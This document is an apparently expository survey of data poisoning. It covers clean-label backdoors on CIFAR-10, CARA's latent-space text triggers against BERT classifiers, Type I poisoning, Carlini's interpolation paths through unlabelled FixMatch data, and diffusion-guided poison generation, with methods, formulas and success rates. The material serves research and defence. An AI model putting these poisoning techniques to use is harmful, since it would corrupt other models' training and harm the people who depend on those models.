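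$$x = G\big((1-\tau)\,z_1 + \tau\,z_2\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the share of the way moved towards the wrong class. At $\tau = 0$ this is the reconstruction of the first image, and at $\tau = 1$ it is that of the second. (The formula printed in the paper has the two weights the other way round, but its figures and experiments use $\tau$ in this sense.) The attacker adds the trigger to $x$ and keeps the label of the first image.

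Linear interpolation shortens typical Gaussian codes by only about 18% at $\tau = 0.2$, compared with 29% at the midpoint, so image quality should drop less.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry compared $\tau$ values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with deer as the target class. At 0 and 0.1 the attack did about as well as with unmodified deer. At 0.2 and 0.3 it did much better, at least when 6% of the deer were poisoned. The images at $\tau = 0$ had already lost detail in the reconstruction, and that alone didn't help, so the improvement came from the shift towards another class.

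Larger values made the attack stronger and the labels less plausible. The researchers chose 0.2, where the images usually still looked like their class. In the final version, they report that every image they inspected at this setting matched its label. They judged the images themselves, and outside viewers might have found some of the blurrier ones hard to identify.

An image a fifth of the way along the path should be hard for a classifier to label correctly, but its label should still look right to people, perhaps with some effort. It differs from pGAN's digits, many of which people could read either way.

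### Results on CIFAR-10

Turner and colleagues made each of the ten classes the target in turn. Each class has 5,000 training images, and they poisoned 20, 75, 300, 1,250 or all 5,000 of those in the target class. Three hundred images are 6% of the target class but only 0.6% of the whole training set. In the basic tests, the trigger was fully visible, and they trained the network without randomly cropping or flipping the images.

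Poisoning with GAN images at $\tau = 0.2$ was clearly more effective than poisoning with unmodified images, especially when the attacker poisoned 75 or 300 images. Accuracy on ordinary test images did not visibly change unless every training image of the target class had the trigger. In that case, the network relied completely on the trigger and misclassified the whole class when the trigger was absent. This lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, about the share of one class in ten.

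Turner and colleagues also tested a method for attackers without a generator, which blends pixels using pictures from CINIC-10, a collection with the same ten classes. These blends worked better than unmodified images but generally worse than the GAN images, so moving through latent space brought some benefit beyond mixing two pictures.

Their other method did better still and needs no generative model. It takes a classifier trained separately from the victim and looks for the small change to an image that raises this classifier's loss the most:

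$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x', y).$$

Evasion attacks also use such adversarial perturbations, but here the attacker applies them to training images and then adds the trigger. In the main tests, the limit $\varepsilon$ was 300, measured as straight-line distance over all 3,072 colour values of an image. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly, would change each value by about 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. With only 75 of these images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half the classes.

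### Why perturbations beat the GAN

Turner and colleagues suggest that the GAN images failed to do better because they were blurry. A blurry bird has few recognizable bird features, but it has few frog features either. A network can learn such an image by giving the trigger a modest weight, because nothing in the picture conflicts with the label. That weight is not enough to outweigh the features of a frog in a sharp test photograph. By contrast, a perturbed image has features that the network associates with the wrong class, sometimes too faint for people to see, so the trigger has to outweigh them during training as well.

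In the calculation above, blur can only reduce the evidence $m$ towards 0, while a perturbation can make it negative. For a backdoor, the attacker would therefore rather use a poisoned image that people place firmly in the target class but a classifier places firmly outside it than one with $m = 0$.

To test the explanation, they added random noise to dog images before adding the trigger. A little noise generally made the attack stronger, since the dogs were harder to recognise but still visible. With a lot of noise, the images contained almost nothing except the trigger, and the attack failed. This fits the explanation, but the evidence is indirect because noise and blur degrade images differently. A more direct test would repeat the attack with a generator that produces sharper images. In the deer experiment, success kept rising up to the largest $\tau$ tested, which suggests that blur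 was not yet the limiting factor there.

The trigger in both methods is a black-and-white square in the corner, which is easy to notice. Turner and colleagues also tried a faint version that changes the brightness of the corner pixels by as little as 16 levels. The random cropping and flipping common in training made a trigger in one corner almost useless, so they put it in all four. With this design, the attack worked with about 300 or more perturbed images per class. The attacker can still use the full-strength trigger at test time, when nobody may be checking. It almost always succeeded wherever the faint one succeeded more than 20% of the time.

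### Later tests of the hard-image idea

An attacker can also pick images that are already hard to classify instead of editing them. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) sorted the images of a target class by difficulty and found that a trigger works better on the harder ones. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes three earlier ways to measure difficulty: the loss of a clean model on the image, the size of its gradient, and how often the model learns and then forgets the image during training.

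The best comparison of ties and outright errors comes from text. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) trained a surrogate classifier and used it to estimate the probability of the correct label for each text in the target class. They put triggers into the texts just above 50%, those just below 50%, or those with the lowest probabilities. Across three datasets and four types of classifier, these methods worked better than random selection, and choosing the texts with the lowest probabilities generally worked best. This is the order the small calculation predicts. Some texts that a good classifier finds least likely to belong to their class may be mislabeled in the original data, so the chosen samples needn't all look correctly labeled to a careful reader.

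Difficulty also matters when the training set contains generated images. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, found that existing clean-label backdoors do much worse on such images than on natural photographs. They start from a theorem that sets a minimum for how well a backdoor performs. This minimum rises as a clean classifier becomes less confident in the true class of triggered images. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, that confidence averaged 0.33 for natural images and 0.45 for generated ones, which fits the earlier finding that generated images tend to be easier to classify. But on a collection of pet photographs, the figures were 0.29 and 0.30, a difference too small to explain much.

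Their own method moves the trigger into the latent space of Stable Diffusion. It learns one fixed change,

$$z' = (1 + w)\,z + b,$$

and applies it to the noisy code of each poisoned image partway through generation. The attacker chooses $w$ and $b$ so that a surrogate classifier assigns the resulting images to the target class, whatever they show. The later steps of generation then make the change less visible. Average confidence fell to 0.38 on the ImageNet subset and 0.23 on the pets, and the attack success rate rose by 46.43% on average. No image moves towards a particular other class here, because the movement in latent space is itself the trigger.

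Other results limit what one can conclude from the CIFAR-10 experiments. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) reports a benchmark on TinyImageNet, a larger collection of small photographs, in which the attack of Turner and colleagues succeeded only 3% of the time. The victims took a pretrained network and trained only a new final layer. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), which introduced the benchmark, notes that the attack is meant for networks trained from scratch. This mismatch probably explains much of the failure, since a network whose earlier layers are fixed can't learn to detect a new pattern.

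Hard images are not always necessary, either. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, added a faint pattern to correctly labelled and otherwise unmodified images. They derived the pattern $\delta$ by maximising

$$\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta,$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the pixels of natural images vary together. This measure is large for patterns that natural images rarely contain. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, so under a simple model of that similarity the best pattern is a checkerboard that alternates from one pixel to the next. With changes of at most 10 brightness levels, 20 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 gave an attack success rate of 95.72%. That is the smallest number Turner and colleagues tried, and at that number their attacks did little.

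So unmodified images failed in the 2019 experiments partly because of the corner pattern. At the start of training, every image is hard for a network to classify, even a plain photograph of a bird. If the network can learn a pattern faster than it learns birds, the pattern may gain a large weight before the birds become easy. The small calculation omits this effect because it holds the evidence in the image fixed from the start.

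### CARA: adding a topic to a text

Text is harder to alter gradually because words are discrete. Inserting the same string into many reviews also tends to produce errors that a reader would notice. In *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2020) used an autoencoder, CARA, to add a trigger to a text's latent code, so that the decoded text would contain the trigger in ordinary words.

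CARA separates the class of a text from the rest of its content. An encoder turns the text into a code, and a classifier is trained to predict the class from that code. The encoder is trained to make the classifier fail, which pushes information about the class out of the code. Each class has its own decoder, which adds the class back when it generates text from the code. A discriminator compares the codes of real texts with codes that a generator makes from random noise. The encoder and generator are both trained to make the two kinds of code indistinguishable, which keeps the latent space smooth.

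The trigger is a direction in latent space, which Chan and colleagues call a signature. For restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, they averaged the codes of all reviews containing the word "Asian" to get one signature $\delta$, and those containing "waitress" to get another. To poison a review, they added the signature to its code $z$ and rescaled the result to length one:

$$z' = \frac{z + \lambda\delta}{\|z + \lambda\delta\|}.$$

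Both $z$ and $\delta$ have length one, and $\lambda$ was usually 2, so the signature counted twice as much as the review. If the two are at right angles, the new code has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the signature and 0.45 with the original review. Much of the original review is lost in the examples. One calling someone "clever, funny and very engaging" came out as "This place is good Asian food."

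The decoder for positive reviews then wrote the new text, and the attacker labelled it "negative". CARA's poisoned samples are therefore not ambiguous. They keep their original class and receive the wrong label afterwards, as in the original backdoor attack. Five people judged 100 texts of each kind, with the majority deciding:

| Share of texts judged | Real reviews | With "Asian" signature | With "waitress" signature | Real reviews, words shuffled |
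|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 98% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Natural | 96% | 29% | 61% | 5% |
| To mention Asian ethnicity | 11% | 56% | 0% | 10% |
| To mention a woman | 2% | 0% | 86% | 1% |

Almost every poisoned review would strike a reader as mislabelled, and many would seem odd. The "waitress" signature worked better than "Asian", probably because 1,522 training reviews contained "waitress" and only 420 contained "Asian". The "waitress" reviews were more predictable to a language model than real ones, with an average perplexity of 20.3 against 25.9, but people judged only 61% of them natural. Like the likelihood scores of blended photographs, perplexity is a poor guide to what people would notice.

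With 1% poison, BERT, a widely used language model fine-tuned here as a classifier, labeled more than 80% of triggered positive reviews as negative. Chan and colleagues give the poisoning rate as a share of the class they altered, in this case the positive reviews. Success dropped sharply at about 0.2% for the "Asian" signature and about 0.05% for "waitress", and below those rates the classifiers behaved almost as if there were no poison. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed close to normal. One would expect wrong labels to produce such a strong effect, because everything else in a positive review is evidence against the label "negative", so the trigger has to gain a large weight.

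CARA also generated the triggered test reviews behind these results, so a classifier could have learned to recognise CARA's somewhat strange style together with the topic. The experiments therefore don't show how often a genuine positive review that mentions a waitress would be classified as negative, which is the kind of discrimination the researchers warn about.

They also attacked classifiers for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. CARA rewrote only the second sentence. The signature this time was not a topic but a direction chosen to lie far from the codes of the target class. The results for BERT on two standard collections, MNLI and SNLI, were as follows:

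| Collection and change of label | No poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, "follows" to "contradicts" | 20.8% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| MNLI, "contradicts" to "follows" | 0.5% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| SNLI, "follows" to "contradicts" | 54.5% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| SNLI, "contradicts" to "follows" | 0.03% | 98.7% | 99.4% |

On SNLI, a classifier trained without poison already labeled 54.5% of the rewritten sentences as contradictions, so the poison accounts only for the rise above that rate. CARA had probably changed the meaning of many of these sentences, since one that drifts from its original topic can easily stop following from the first sentence in the pair. For those pairs, the label "contradicts" may even be correct. In the opposite direction, the clean classifier's rate was close to zero, so the poison accounts for nearly the entire effect.

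### Type I poisoning: changing the image while the network's answer stays fixed

Most evasion attacks change a classifier's prediction without changing the input's true class. In *Adversarial Attack Type I*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018) studied the opposite failure, in which the true class changes but the prediction doesn't. They turned a 3 into an 8 that a network still classified as a 3. The name comes from statistics, where a type I error is a false positive, here the prediction of "3" for an 8.

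Such images exist because a network can reach high accuracy without learning everything that people use to tell classes apart. Tang and colleagues call what it doesn't learn "missing features". In one example, the classes were two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 0.8 and 1, and the network could use only 90 of the dimensions. It made fewer than one error in 10,000 on random points, because 90 coordinates are almost always enough to determine the radius. But moving a point from the inner sphere to the outer one along the ten ignored dimensions would not change the network's output at all.

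To do this with images, they built a supervised variational autoencoder, which adds a classifier $f_2$ that reads the class from the latent code. This classifier stands in for human judgment. The attack starts from the code of a real image with label $y$ and adjusts the code $z$ to lower

$$-\log f_2(y' \mid z) + \alpha\,(1 - D(z)) + k\,\mathcal{L}_1(\mathrm{dec}(z),\, y) + \gamma\,\|z\|.$$

The first term moves the code to a new class $y'$. The third is the attacked network's loss on the decoded image under the *old* label, so it is low when the network still predicts that label. The other two terms keep the code in the region where the decoder works, using $D$ to check whether it resembles the codes of real images. The weight $k$ starts at zero and grows, so the image can change properly before the third term moves the network's prediction back to the old label. In one run, a 4 turned into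 a 5 that the network still classified as a 4 with 99.41% confidence.

They also changed the apparent sex of people in photographs while a face recognition network still identified them as the same person. Thirty annotators checked the results for 1,000 photographs. On average, 69.8% of the changes succeeded, meaning that the image still showed a face, the person's apparent sex had changed, and the network's identification had not.

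Wang, Chen and Huang (2025), in *Type I poisoning attack and its feature analysis*, turned this into a targeted poisoning attack. For example, to make a network classify one particular 3 as an 8, the attacker redraws training images of 3s as 8s while keeping the network's output at "3". People correctly label the redrawn images "8". Training on them moves the class boundary so that they fall on the 8 side. If they surround the chosen 3, it ends up on the 8 side too.

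Wang and colleagues' attack changes the class that people see in an image but keeps the classifier's prediction, the reverse of what Turner and colleagues did with label-consistent backdoors. Both methods produce an image that people and the network place in different classes, with a label that matches what people see. Ideally, the image isn't ambiguous to either. Wang and colleagues argue that type I poisoning is fundamentally different from earlier clean-label attacks because it exploits missing features instead of superfluous ones. This may be true of how the attacker makes the samples, but it's less clear that the finished samples would affect the victim's training differently.

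Tests of the attack on CIFAR-10 used poison amounting to 0.1% of the training set, or about 40 images. Five types of network were each attacked 577 times, with each attack aimed at one test image. The success rate ranged from 71.64% to 79.57%. These networks had clean accuracies of 92.6% to 96.3%, so ordinary errors can explain only a small part of the attack's success.

Four defences that blur, mix or partly cover training images had reported success rates between 17.85% and 24.21% on one of the networks, ResNet50. The researchers take this as a sign that defences against earlier clean-label attacks don't work against this one. Even without a defence, 23.36% of the attacks on ResNet50 failed. If a defence's success rate is the share of attacks that fail, three of the four did no better than having no defence, and the fourth did better by less than one percentage point.

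It is harder to say whether the labels would look right to people. Wang and colleagues did not report having people check the images, and relied on the autoencoder's own classifier to determine what each one shows. Variational autoencoders handle digits and centred faces easily, but CIFAR-10 photographs vary much more and tend to come out blurry. The classifier might confidently label one of these images as a horse when an annotator could not tell what it shows.

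## Paths of unlabelled samples in semi-supervised learning

In the attacks described so far, every poisoned sample has a label before training. In semi-supervised learning, most of the data has no labels, and the model supplies them during training. An attacker who adds unlabelled images has no label to disguise, but can't choose one either. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) makes the model assign the wrong label by inserting a chain of images that leads gradually from a correctly labelled example to the image that the model should misclassify.

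### Training on a model's own guesses

FixMatch is a widely studied semi-supervised method. For each unlabelled image $u$, it makes a slightly altered copy $T_w(u)$, for example by flipping or shifting the image, and takes the class with the highest probability as a temporary label, or pseudo-label, $\hat y$. If that probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.95, FixMatch alters the image more strongly to get $T_s(u)$ and trains the model to give this version the same label. The loss on a batch of unlabelled images is

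$$\frac{1}{\sum_i m_i}\sum_i m_i\,\big[-\log p_w(\hat y_i \mid T_s(u_i))\big],$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the image passes the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The ordinary loss on the labelled images is added to this. Two other methods, UDA and MixMatch, differ in how they produce and sharpen the guesses, but they also train on the model's current predictions.

With only 250 labelled images, FixMatch reaches about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a similar network trained on all 50,000 labels reaches about 96%. The risk is that the model trains on its own wrong guesses and becomes more confident in them. *ADAPT* (2025), a study of malware detection, calls this "self-poisoning". According to *ReCalMatch* (2026), newer methods adjust the confidence threshold during training or for each class, but most still rely on the classifier's own output to assess its guesses.

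### What unlabelled data can reveal

Unlabelled images help only if their positions carry information about their classes. *A Survey on Deep Semi-supervised Learning* (2021) describes two common assumptions. The cluster assumption is that two inputs share a class if a short curve connects them without passing through a sparsely populated region. The low-density assumption is that the decision boundary runs through a sparse region. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, treats the low-density assumption as a special case of the cluster assumption.

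The assumption is reasonable when the two bell curves are far apart. With means at −3 and +3 and a variance of 1, inputs are about 45 times rarer at the midpoint than at either mean, so a learner could find the boundary without labels and would need them only to name the two sides. With means at −1 and +1, inputs are most common at 0, where the best boundary lies. Classes that overlap this much, as boots and high-top sneakers might, violate the assumption even without an attack.

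An attacker can deliberately violate the assumption that a sparse region separates the classes by filling that region with samples. Researchers first studied this in clustering, which sorts data into groups without any labels. Single-linkage clustering measures the distance between two groups by their closest members. Suppose it merges groups less than 1 unit apart, and the closest members of two groups are 1.5 apart. A point placed halfway between them is 0.75 from each, so the algorithm merges the two groups. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) credits this idea of a "bridge" to Dutrisac and Skillicorn.

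Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014), in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, tested bridges between groups on Malheur, a tool that groups malicious programs by what they do. Adding 2% of well-chosen samples reduced 40 groups to 5, and adding 5% left a single group. Random samples had no effect because they lay too far from the other samples and formed their own groups. The well-chosen bridges did less damage on a newer malware collection. The attacker could only add behaviours to existing programs, which sometimes made it impossible to place a sample close enough to both groups.

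In the 2013 experiments, the algorithm could change the number of groups to stay as close as possible to the original result. Bridges making up 1% of a set of handwritten digits then caused few mergers, but broke one group into about 34 pieces. The algorithm seems to have been able to avoid merging different digits only by dividing the data much more finely.

### How the label travels along the path

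Carlini adapted the bridge to change the prediction on one chosen image. Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify a particular photograph of a truck, $x^*$, as a bird. The attacker needs one image $x'$ from the labelled set that really shows a bird. The simplest version of the attack blends the pixels of the two photographs,

$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x^*,$$

and adds a series of these blends to the unlabelled data, from $\alpha = 0$, the bird, to $\alpha = 1$, the truck. At a poisoning rate of 0.1% of the unlabelled data, this takes about 50 images on CIFAR-10.

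The model soon learns the labelled bird. The first blends are almost identical to it, so the model comes to give them a high probability of "bird" too. Once that probability passes the threshold, they count as training examples labelled "bird", which raises the probability of "bird" for the next blends, and so on. In the training run that Carlini plotted, the model initially gave the attacker's chosen class a probability of about 10% on every poisoned image, as expected with ten classes. After ten epochs (passes through the data), it classified the image at $\alpha = 0$ correctly. The label then spread along the path in order and reached the target at epoch 80.

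The label can spread because the classifier is smooth. Carlini argues that neural networks have a low Lipschitz constant on average, so a small change to an image usually changes the output only slightly. Training on altered copies of each image strengthens this tendency.

A small calculation shows how smoothness limits the spacing of the images. Measure the classifier's confidence in "bird" by its log-odds, which are about 4.6 at a probability of 99% and about 2.9 at 95%. Suppose training has brought one image on the path to 99%, and the log-odds change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. An image at distance $d$ then has log-odds of at least $4.6 - Ld$, so it is certain to pass a threshold of 95% if

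$$d \le \frac{1.65}{L}.$$

Once training brings that image to 99% too, the same argument applies to the next one. With $L = 1$ and a target 50 units away, 31 steps are enough. A classifier twice as steep would need twice as many. This argument simplifies real training, in which the classifier changes constantly and other images counteract the path's effect.

The argument depends on how quickly the network's output changes along the path the attacker chose, since the label has to spread only along that path. The output usually changes much more slowly there than the true Lipschitz constant, which describes the steepest change anywhere. That constant is large, because evasion attacks show that tiny, well-chosen changes to an input can reverse a network's prediction. Carlini did not measure the average Lipschitz constant, but the order in which the label spread supports the explanation.

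The calculation also suggests why one isolated image fails. A blend halfway to the truck is 25 units from the nearest labelled bird, too far for smoothness to guarantee similar predictions for the two. If no class probability for the blend reaches the threshold, FixMatch does not train on it. If one does, the class may well be "truck", and training on that label reinforces the correct boundary. In Carlini's two-dimensional illustration, a lone poisoned point near the boundary gets the correct label and the boundary barely moves.

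In supervised learning, an image to which the classifier gives equal probability for two classes influences the boundary with a weight of 0.5 if the attacker can label it. In FixMatch, the same image has a weight of zero. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) tries to use images that the standard rule leaves out, and methods like this could change that weight.

The images on the path needn't look like real members of either class, unlike the boots made with pGAN. Pixel blends look like double exposures, but the label still spreads along them. The basic attack can therefore work even when no real samples lie between the two classes.

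### How often the attack worked

Carlini tested the attack on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (larger photographs, 100,000 of them unlabelled). The tests used 40 labelled images each for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 1,000 for STL-10. The table gives the total number of successful attacks for each method across these datasets, though Carlini did not test UDA on STL-10.

| Method | 0.1% of unlabelled data | 0.2% | 0.5% |
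|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 13 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| UDA | 10 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| FixMatch | 20 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| All | 67% | 81% | 91% |

An attack counted as successful only if the model assigned the target to the attacker's chosen class. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed the same.

Each combination of method, dataset and poisoning rate had only eight trials, because one run of FixMatch took 20 hours on a graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and more than five days for STL-10. Seven successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to almost 100%. For example, Carlini reports four successes out of eight in one table and six in another for MixMatch on SVHN with 40 labels and a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The totals are more reliable, but the experiments reused the same image pairs across methods and poisoning rates,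 so the 64 trials in each column amount to fewer than 64 independent tests.

The attack's success depends heavily on which images are used. In a larger experiment, Carlini paired each of 40 labelled images with each of 40 targets from CIFAR-10 and trained a separate FixMatch model for each of the 1,600 pairs. To save time, these models had half the unlabelled data and a quarter of the usual training, and the success rate fell to 51%. Attacks that aimed for "bird" or "cat" succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 25% for "horse". Some labelled images worked with almost any target, while others rarely worked. Carlini could not explain these differences and found no way to predict which images would work without training models.

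### Where to put the images on the path

When there are few images, their spacing determines whether the label reaches the end of the path. Using FixMatch on CIFAR-10, Carlini compared eleven ways of distributing them. In this table, density is the relative number of images placed at each $\alpha$.

| Density along the path | 0.1% of unlabelled data | 0.2% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5-\alpha$ | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
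| Even | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| $\alpha$ | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| $(1-\alpha)^2$ | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The best density places images three times as closely near the labelled example as near the target. With 50 images, it puts about three in the last tenth of the path, whereas $(1-\alpha)^2$ usually puts none there apart from the target itself. With $(1-\alpha)^2$, the label spread about nine tenths of the way, but the target kept its correct class. The density $\alpha$ places so few images near the labelled example that the label usually failed to start spreading, though whenever it got past a quarter of the way, it reached the target.

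Carlini used the best-performing density in the other experiments, so selection partly explains the result of seven out of eight on CIFAR-10. FixMatch was about as vulnerable on the other two datasets, which suggests that the density didn't just happen to suit CIFAR-10. Splitting the images among several paths to the same target worked less well than putting them all on one path, as expected from the spacing argument, because each path would have larger gaps.

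### GAN paths and attackers who know less

A pixel blend of two photographs looks like a double exposure, which even a person who removes only obviously unsuitable pictures could reject. Carlini therefore replaced the blend with a path through a GAN's latent space, adding a short pixel blend at each end because the GAN could not reproduce the two photographs exactly. This attack succeeded in 9 of 10 trials on CIFAR-10 with poison equal to 1% of the unlabelled data, ten times the smallest amount in the main experiments. Carlini attributes the slightly lower success rate to a less direct path. He did not test whether people would accept the GAN images as real photographs.

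Spacing is also harder to control along a GAN path, because equal steps in the latent code produce unequal changes in the image. The largest changes may occur between the two classes, so the path would need more latent codes there.

The basic attack assumes that the attacker knows at least one labelled training image. When Carlini started instead from an arbitrary picture of the wanted class, both ends of the path got the same label, but it was often that of a third class. An image in the middle had happened to pass the threshold first, and its label had spread in both directions. To make the wanted label more likely, Carlini added more paths connecting the starting picture to several others. The attack then succeeded in 17 of 48 trials when 0.5% of the unlabelled data was poisoned, and in 24 of 48 at 1%. The model misclassified the target in every trial, so an attacker who would accept any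 wrong class would always have succeeded.

An attacker may also know the starting parameters of a model that the victim trains further. Carlini used these parameters to find an image very close to the target that the starting model already placed in the wanted class. This made the path much shorter, and the attack worked in 8 of 10 trials at 0.1%. The label spread quickly, but ten trials are too few to establish that the attack succeeded more often than the basic one.

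### Why better methods were easier to poison

Carlini compared seven semi-supervised methods on CIFAR-10, with 250 labels and 0.2% poison. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch. It rarely succeeded against four older methods, which reached an accuracy of only about 60%. Carlini suggests that the better methods extract more information from unlabelled data, including the poison.

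The seven methods differ in many ways, so accuracy might not explain why some are more vulnerable. To test this, Carlini trained the three better methods for fewer steps with a slightly smaller network. Their accuracy fell to between 70% and 80%, and the attack's success rate fell too. This shows that a method's vulnerability depends on how it is trained. It doesn't isolate accuracy, because the label also had less time to travel, and in the plotted run it needed 80 epochs to reach the target. Carlini also acknowledges that the attack might suit recent methods because it was developed on them, though its simplicity makes this unlikely.

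Under both explanations, a method becomes accurate with few labels by spreading them reliably to similar images, and the attack depends on the same process. It would be hard to stop the label from spreading along the path without losing some of the benefit of unlabelled data.

Additional labels also raise accuracy, but they leave the model less to infer. In tests at 0.1% poison on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the attack's overall success rate fell from 73% with 40 labels to 63% with 250 and 54% with 4,000. Most of the decline came from CIFAR-10, where successes out of eight fell from five to one against MixMatch and from five to two against UDA. FixMatch, the most accurate of the three methods, was as vulnerable with 4,000 labels as with 40 on both datasets, so more labels may help but don't reliably protect it.

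### Later attacks through unlabelled data

Later researchers have mostly used unlabelled data to plant backdoors. Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, come closest to testing ambiguous samples directly. They blended the pixels of target-class images with those of other classes, added a trigger, and inserted 500 of these blended images (1% of the training set) into the unlabelled part of CIFAR-10. The victim trained with FixMatch.

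When the other image contributed 20% of the blend, the attack worked well on average but poorly for several target classes. At 40% it worked consistently, and at 60% it failed. In supervised learning, the label stayed fixed, so making the images harder to recognise with stronger perturbations kept improving the attack. FixMatch predicts the label instead, and its predictions for heavily blended images are scattered over many classes. The trigger then appears with many different labels, and the model learns to ignore it.

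A few very ambiguous images can still help an attack. Connor and Emanuele found that an attack on the "automobile" class became much more effective when 50 of the 500 images were blends containing 55% of another class and the rest were ordinary automobiles with the trigger. The ordinary images probably teach the model a weak link between the trigger and the class. Once that link is strong enough to determine how the model labels the blends, training on them strengthens it further. The attack success rate typically stayed low for a long time, then rose suddenly during training.

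In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022) put a faint grid over ordinary images of the target class instead of using blends. With 0.2% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate exceeded 80% in most combinations of dataset and method. They also tried an interpolation path from ordinary images to versions with a strong trigger, but its success rate was not high. They suspect that the images with a weak trigger received the right label but that the model learned little about the trigger from them. This limits the use of paths for backdoors, which must work on any triggered image, but doesn't contradict Carlini's results for single targets.

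The paper's other results partly support the link between accuracy and vulnerability. With a few exceptions, the backdoor worked less well for target classes that the model recognised less accurately, because fewer of the poisoned images received the intended label. The number of labelled images had no consistent effect on the success rate, which stayed above 70% throughout that test.

The weakness persists in newer work. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports that backdoors planted only in the unlabelled data succeeded 84.7% of the time on average when the victim used no special defence. None of these later experiments repeats Carlini's attack on a single image, so the evidence that poisoning unlabelled data works is broader than the evidence for paths in particular.

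Carlini expected self-supervised learning, which learns general features from data without labels, to be vulnerable too. Later studies support this for contrastive learning, a self-supervised approach that trains a network to give similar features to different views of the same image. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) describes an attack that splices pictures of the target class together with other inputs, so that training makes their features alike. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) considers an attacker who poisons at most about 0.5% of the data and knows neither the network nor the training settings. These attacks also exploit a rule about which images belong together, but they build the connection into single composite images instead of a chain.

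## Diffusion models steered towards hard or mixed images

A GAN turns a latent code into an image in one pass, so an attacker who wants a particular kind of image has to find the right code. A diffusion model builds an image over many steps, and an attacker can steer it at each one. Researchers have used this to make images that fit two classes, and also to make clear images of one class that work unusually well as poison. So far, the experimental evidence is stronger for the clear images.

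### How guidance works

At each step, the network takes the noisy image $x_t$ and estimates the noise $\hat\epsilon$ in it. Subtracting that noise gives an estimate of the finished image:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

The sampler takes a small step towards this estimate and repeats the process. Early estimates are blurry because many different images could have produced the same noisy input, and they sharpen as the noise decreases.

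The predicted noise also gives the score, which is the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable fastest. It equals $-\hat\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. By Bayes' rule, the score for images of a class $y$ splits into two parts:

$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t).$$

Classifier guidance steers a diffusion model by adding a classifier's gradient, usually multiplied by a guidance strength $s$, to the model's score. The original method needs a classifier trained on noisy images. A later version, universal guidance, instead applies an ordinary classifier to $\hat x_0$, the model's estimate of the clean image. Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* that this lets any existing classifier or loss function steer the model, but slows generation. An attacker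 can therefore steer the model with a poisoning loss.

Text prompts usually work through classifier-free guidance, which needs no separate classifier. The network predicts the noise once with the prompt $c$ and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t) + g\,\big[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t)\big].$$

A guidance scale $g$ above 1 makes the image match the prompt more strongly than typical training images do.

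### Steering towards two classes at once

To generate an image between classes $a$ and $b$, one can steer towards both by increasing $\tfrac12\log p_a + \tfrac12\log p_b$. With only two classes, the derivative of this sum with respect to the classifier's log-odds for $a$ is $\tfrac12 - p_a$. The guidance therefore pulls towards the less probable class and vanishes when both are equally probable.

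In the example with two bell curves, suppose the classes have variance 1 and centres at −3 and +3. Guidance at full strength multiplies the density of the data by $\sqrt{p_a p_b}$, which gives a single bell curve centred at 0. With an ideal sampler, the share of samples within 1 of the boundary rises from 2% in the genuine data to 68%.

This procedure does not guarantee a realistic image, because the diffusion model has had hardly any training data from the sparse region between two classes. Stronger guidance makes this worse by letting the classifier's part of the sum outweigh the part that keeps images realistic. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the digit study mentioned in the background, shows the extreme case, in which boundary images made without a diffusion model were so noisy that people labelled them almost at random.

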